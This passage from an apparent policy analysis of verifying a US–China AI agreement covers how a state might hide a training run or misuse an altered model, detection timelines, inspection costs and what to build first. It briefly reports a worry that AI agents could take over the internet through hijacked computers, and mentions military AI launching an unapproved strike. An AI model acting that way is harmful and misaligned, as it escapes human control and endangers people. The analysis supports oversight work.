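To break the ban, the inspected state moves 10,000 H100-equivalents to a secret site, where it plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips would cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, which is cheap for a government. Equipping the site takes 180 days and training takes another 289, so the model is ready on day 469.

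| First sign of the secret site | Who sees it | Day of first sign | Day the response takes effect | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from declared data centres in a quarterly recount | Inspectors | 90 | 180 | 289 |
| New cooling equipment in satellite images | The verifying state's analysts | 240 | 330 | 139 |
| A report from an engineer after the run | Inspectors or an intelligence agency | 480 | 570 | −101 |

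If the recount exposes the theft, the verifying state can act before training begins. But a recount covers only declared chips, so a state that left smuggled chips out of its original declaration would pass. Analysts might also overlook a concealed site of this size.

A response on day 330 would stop the training run about halfway through. By then the site would have performed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some fifty times the limit, and the state would have saved copies of the unfinished model. Closing the site would prevent the state from finishing the model, but the state would still have those copies. After day 469 the state could hide finished copies anywhere, and the other country could only punish the state, defend itself or resume its own training.

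The ban on unmonitored clusters provides most of the warning because it makes the site illegal as soon as the state connects more than a few chips, which could be months before training starts. If the agreement limited only training, the breach would begin on about day 183, when the run passed 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who found the half-built site before then would not have found a violation.

Using 100,000 H100-equivalents would shorten training to 29 days, so it would end on day 209, a month before the satellite images in the table. But a building site ten times as large would be easier to notice during the first 180 days.

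Confirmation within 30 days also depends on who can order an inspection. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections are approved by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, whose proactive decisions need every member's consent. If that requirement covered inspections, the suspected state could block a visit to its own secret site. An agreement that depends on speed has to let either country order an inspection of the other.

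The state could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and training on its declared chips. Everyone would know on the first day, but a million H100-equivalents, a little less than Chinese companies own, could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in 29, well before a response that takes 60 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The best deterrent to an open breach is probably the other country's ability to train a comparable model just as quickly, since it would keep its chips too.

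The state could break the second rule much faster. For example, it could retrain an approved model to help attack networks. This retraining would take 10^22 FLOP, or about seven hours on 1,000 chips. The state could then use the altered model for 0.1% of the ten million requests its monitored data centres answer each day.

Inspectors might notice discrepancies by re-running a random sample of the answers that network taps recorded. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, such records could show which model produced an answer, on what hardware and when.

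If inspectors re-run 100 answers a day with the approved weights, they have an even chance of finding a false one within 7 days and a 95% chance within 30. Detection is therefore quicker than in most cases under the ban, but the state will have been using the forbidden model from the first day. If detection takes 7 days, and confirmation and response take another 90, that model will have given almost a million forbidden answers. If the agreement required the operator to suspend the service as soon as inspectors found a mismatch, the number would be about 70,000. A behavioural rule therefore needs a response that both countries have authorised in advance, even though innocent faults would cause some suspensions.

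The result is worse if the state runs the altered model on a few chips at an undeclared address. The taps record nothing, and the verifying state may learn of the breach only when somebody breaks into its networks. Even then, it would have to prove which government was responsible and that a forbidden model had helped. The problem is more severe for the understanding on military AI, because the first sign of a breach might be a strike that no human had approved.

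When a breach is careless, however, a response can prevent most of the harm. If a public chatbot gives dangerous help because its developer made a mistake, a tester may discover this in a day, and the inspected state will usually want to correct it.

### What each approach costs, and how long it lasts

| Approach | Main expense | What the rival learns | Benefits forgone | What ends its usefulness |
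|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Lost business for AI companies and investors | Where the chips are, what they do and what researchers work on | More capable general models, perhaps for decades | Training methods that need few chips |
| Tests before wide release | Monitoring hardware and a shared data centre | Test results, and more if the equipment leaks | Models that fail, and time lost to testing | Each significant update, until someone repeats the test |
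| Warning of large runs | Record-keeping and a joint secretariat | The timing and scale of each country's AI projects | Few, since development continues | New abilities that need no large training run |
| Whole-lab inspection | Many expert inspectors | Nearly everything a company records | Depends on the rule that inspectors enforce | A government that withdraws access |
| Lead or deterrence | Export controls, intelligence and preparations for sabotage | Whatever spies can find | Trade, and cooperation on shared dangers | A rival that catches up or hides its projects |

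Inspection is cheap compared with the hardware it would regulate. The most demanding company audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several million dollars a year, far less than the 10,000 chips in the example. The largest drawback of a ban is losing the benefits of the AI that nobody builds. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a halt of several decades from diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues would reply that extinction would kill everyone. A verification expert cannot resolve that disagreement, though better safety tests could narrow it by showing which new models a government could safely permit.

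A ban also becomes harder to verify as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, inspectors who must find sites of 10,000 chips today will have to find sites of about 3,300 next year and 370 in three years. Searches from outside already struggle to find sites of 10,000. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, though reluctantly. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to reach many of them. But the agreement would then cover people's work and conversations as well as data centres.

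The results of behaviour tests stay valid for a much shorter time, but the tests are easy to repeat once the equipment is in place. The taps, the shared data centre and the trained inspectors remain useful when the rules change. If a ban were agreed later, inspectors could use the same equipment to confirm that a data centre is running only approved models.

### What to build first

A count of the chips should come first, because every approach except a simple lead depends on it, and every year without tracking adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if governments could stop new chips from entering unmonitored channels, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues warn against registering only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends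 on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Data centres should also start keeping tamper-evident records before any treaty requires inspectors to read them, since erased chips hold no trace of past work. Operators could keep the records and publish only hashes of them, so neither government would have to reveal anything until both had agreed on rules for access.

The next step depends on how much time remains. Harack and colleagues base their more hopeful assessment on five years of serious effort. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, equipment that takes five years to develop would arrive too late for the first dangerous systems. Governments would have to start by relying on people, through inspections of data centres,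 interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. As the equipment improved, inspectors would need less access, which would give the inspected state more reason to let the arrangement continue.

Requiring countries to declare their training runs would be a sensible first rule, since neither country would have to stop and the rule would test whether the records are accurate. Tests for dangers that both governments fear, such as help with biological weapons, could follow soon after, because neither would have much reason to cheat. A cap requires more trust in the search for hidden sites. Governments that might want a cap should prepare it early and agree on what would trigger it, such as a model that could automate most AI research. If they waited until such a model appeared,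 negotiating the details could take longer than copying the model.

Scher and colleagues also favour stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency, although they see these as steps towards a full halt. The United States and China could begin with the dialogue that Xinhua announced in September. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. As a modest first exercise, each country could count the chips in one of its own data centres while the other's inspectors watched, and time how long the inspectors took to notice that some were missing.
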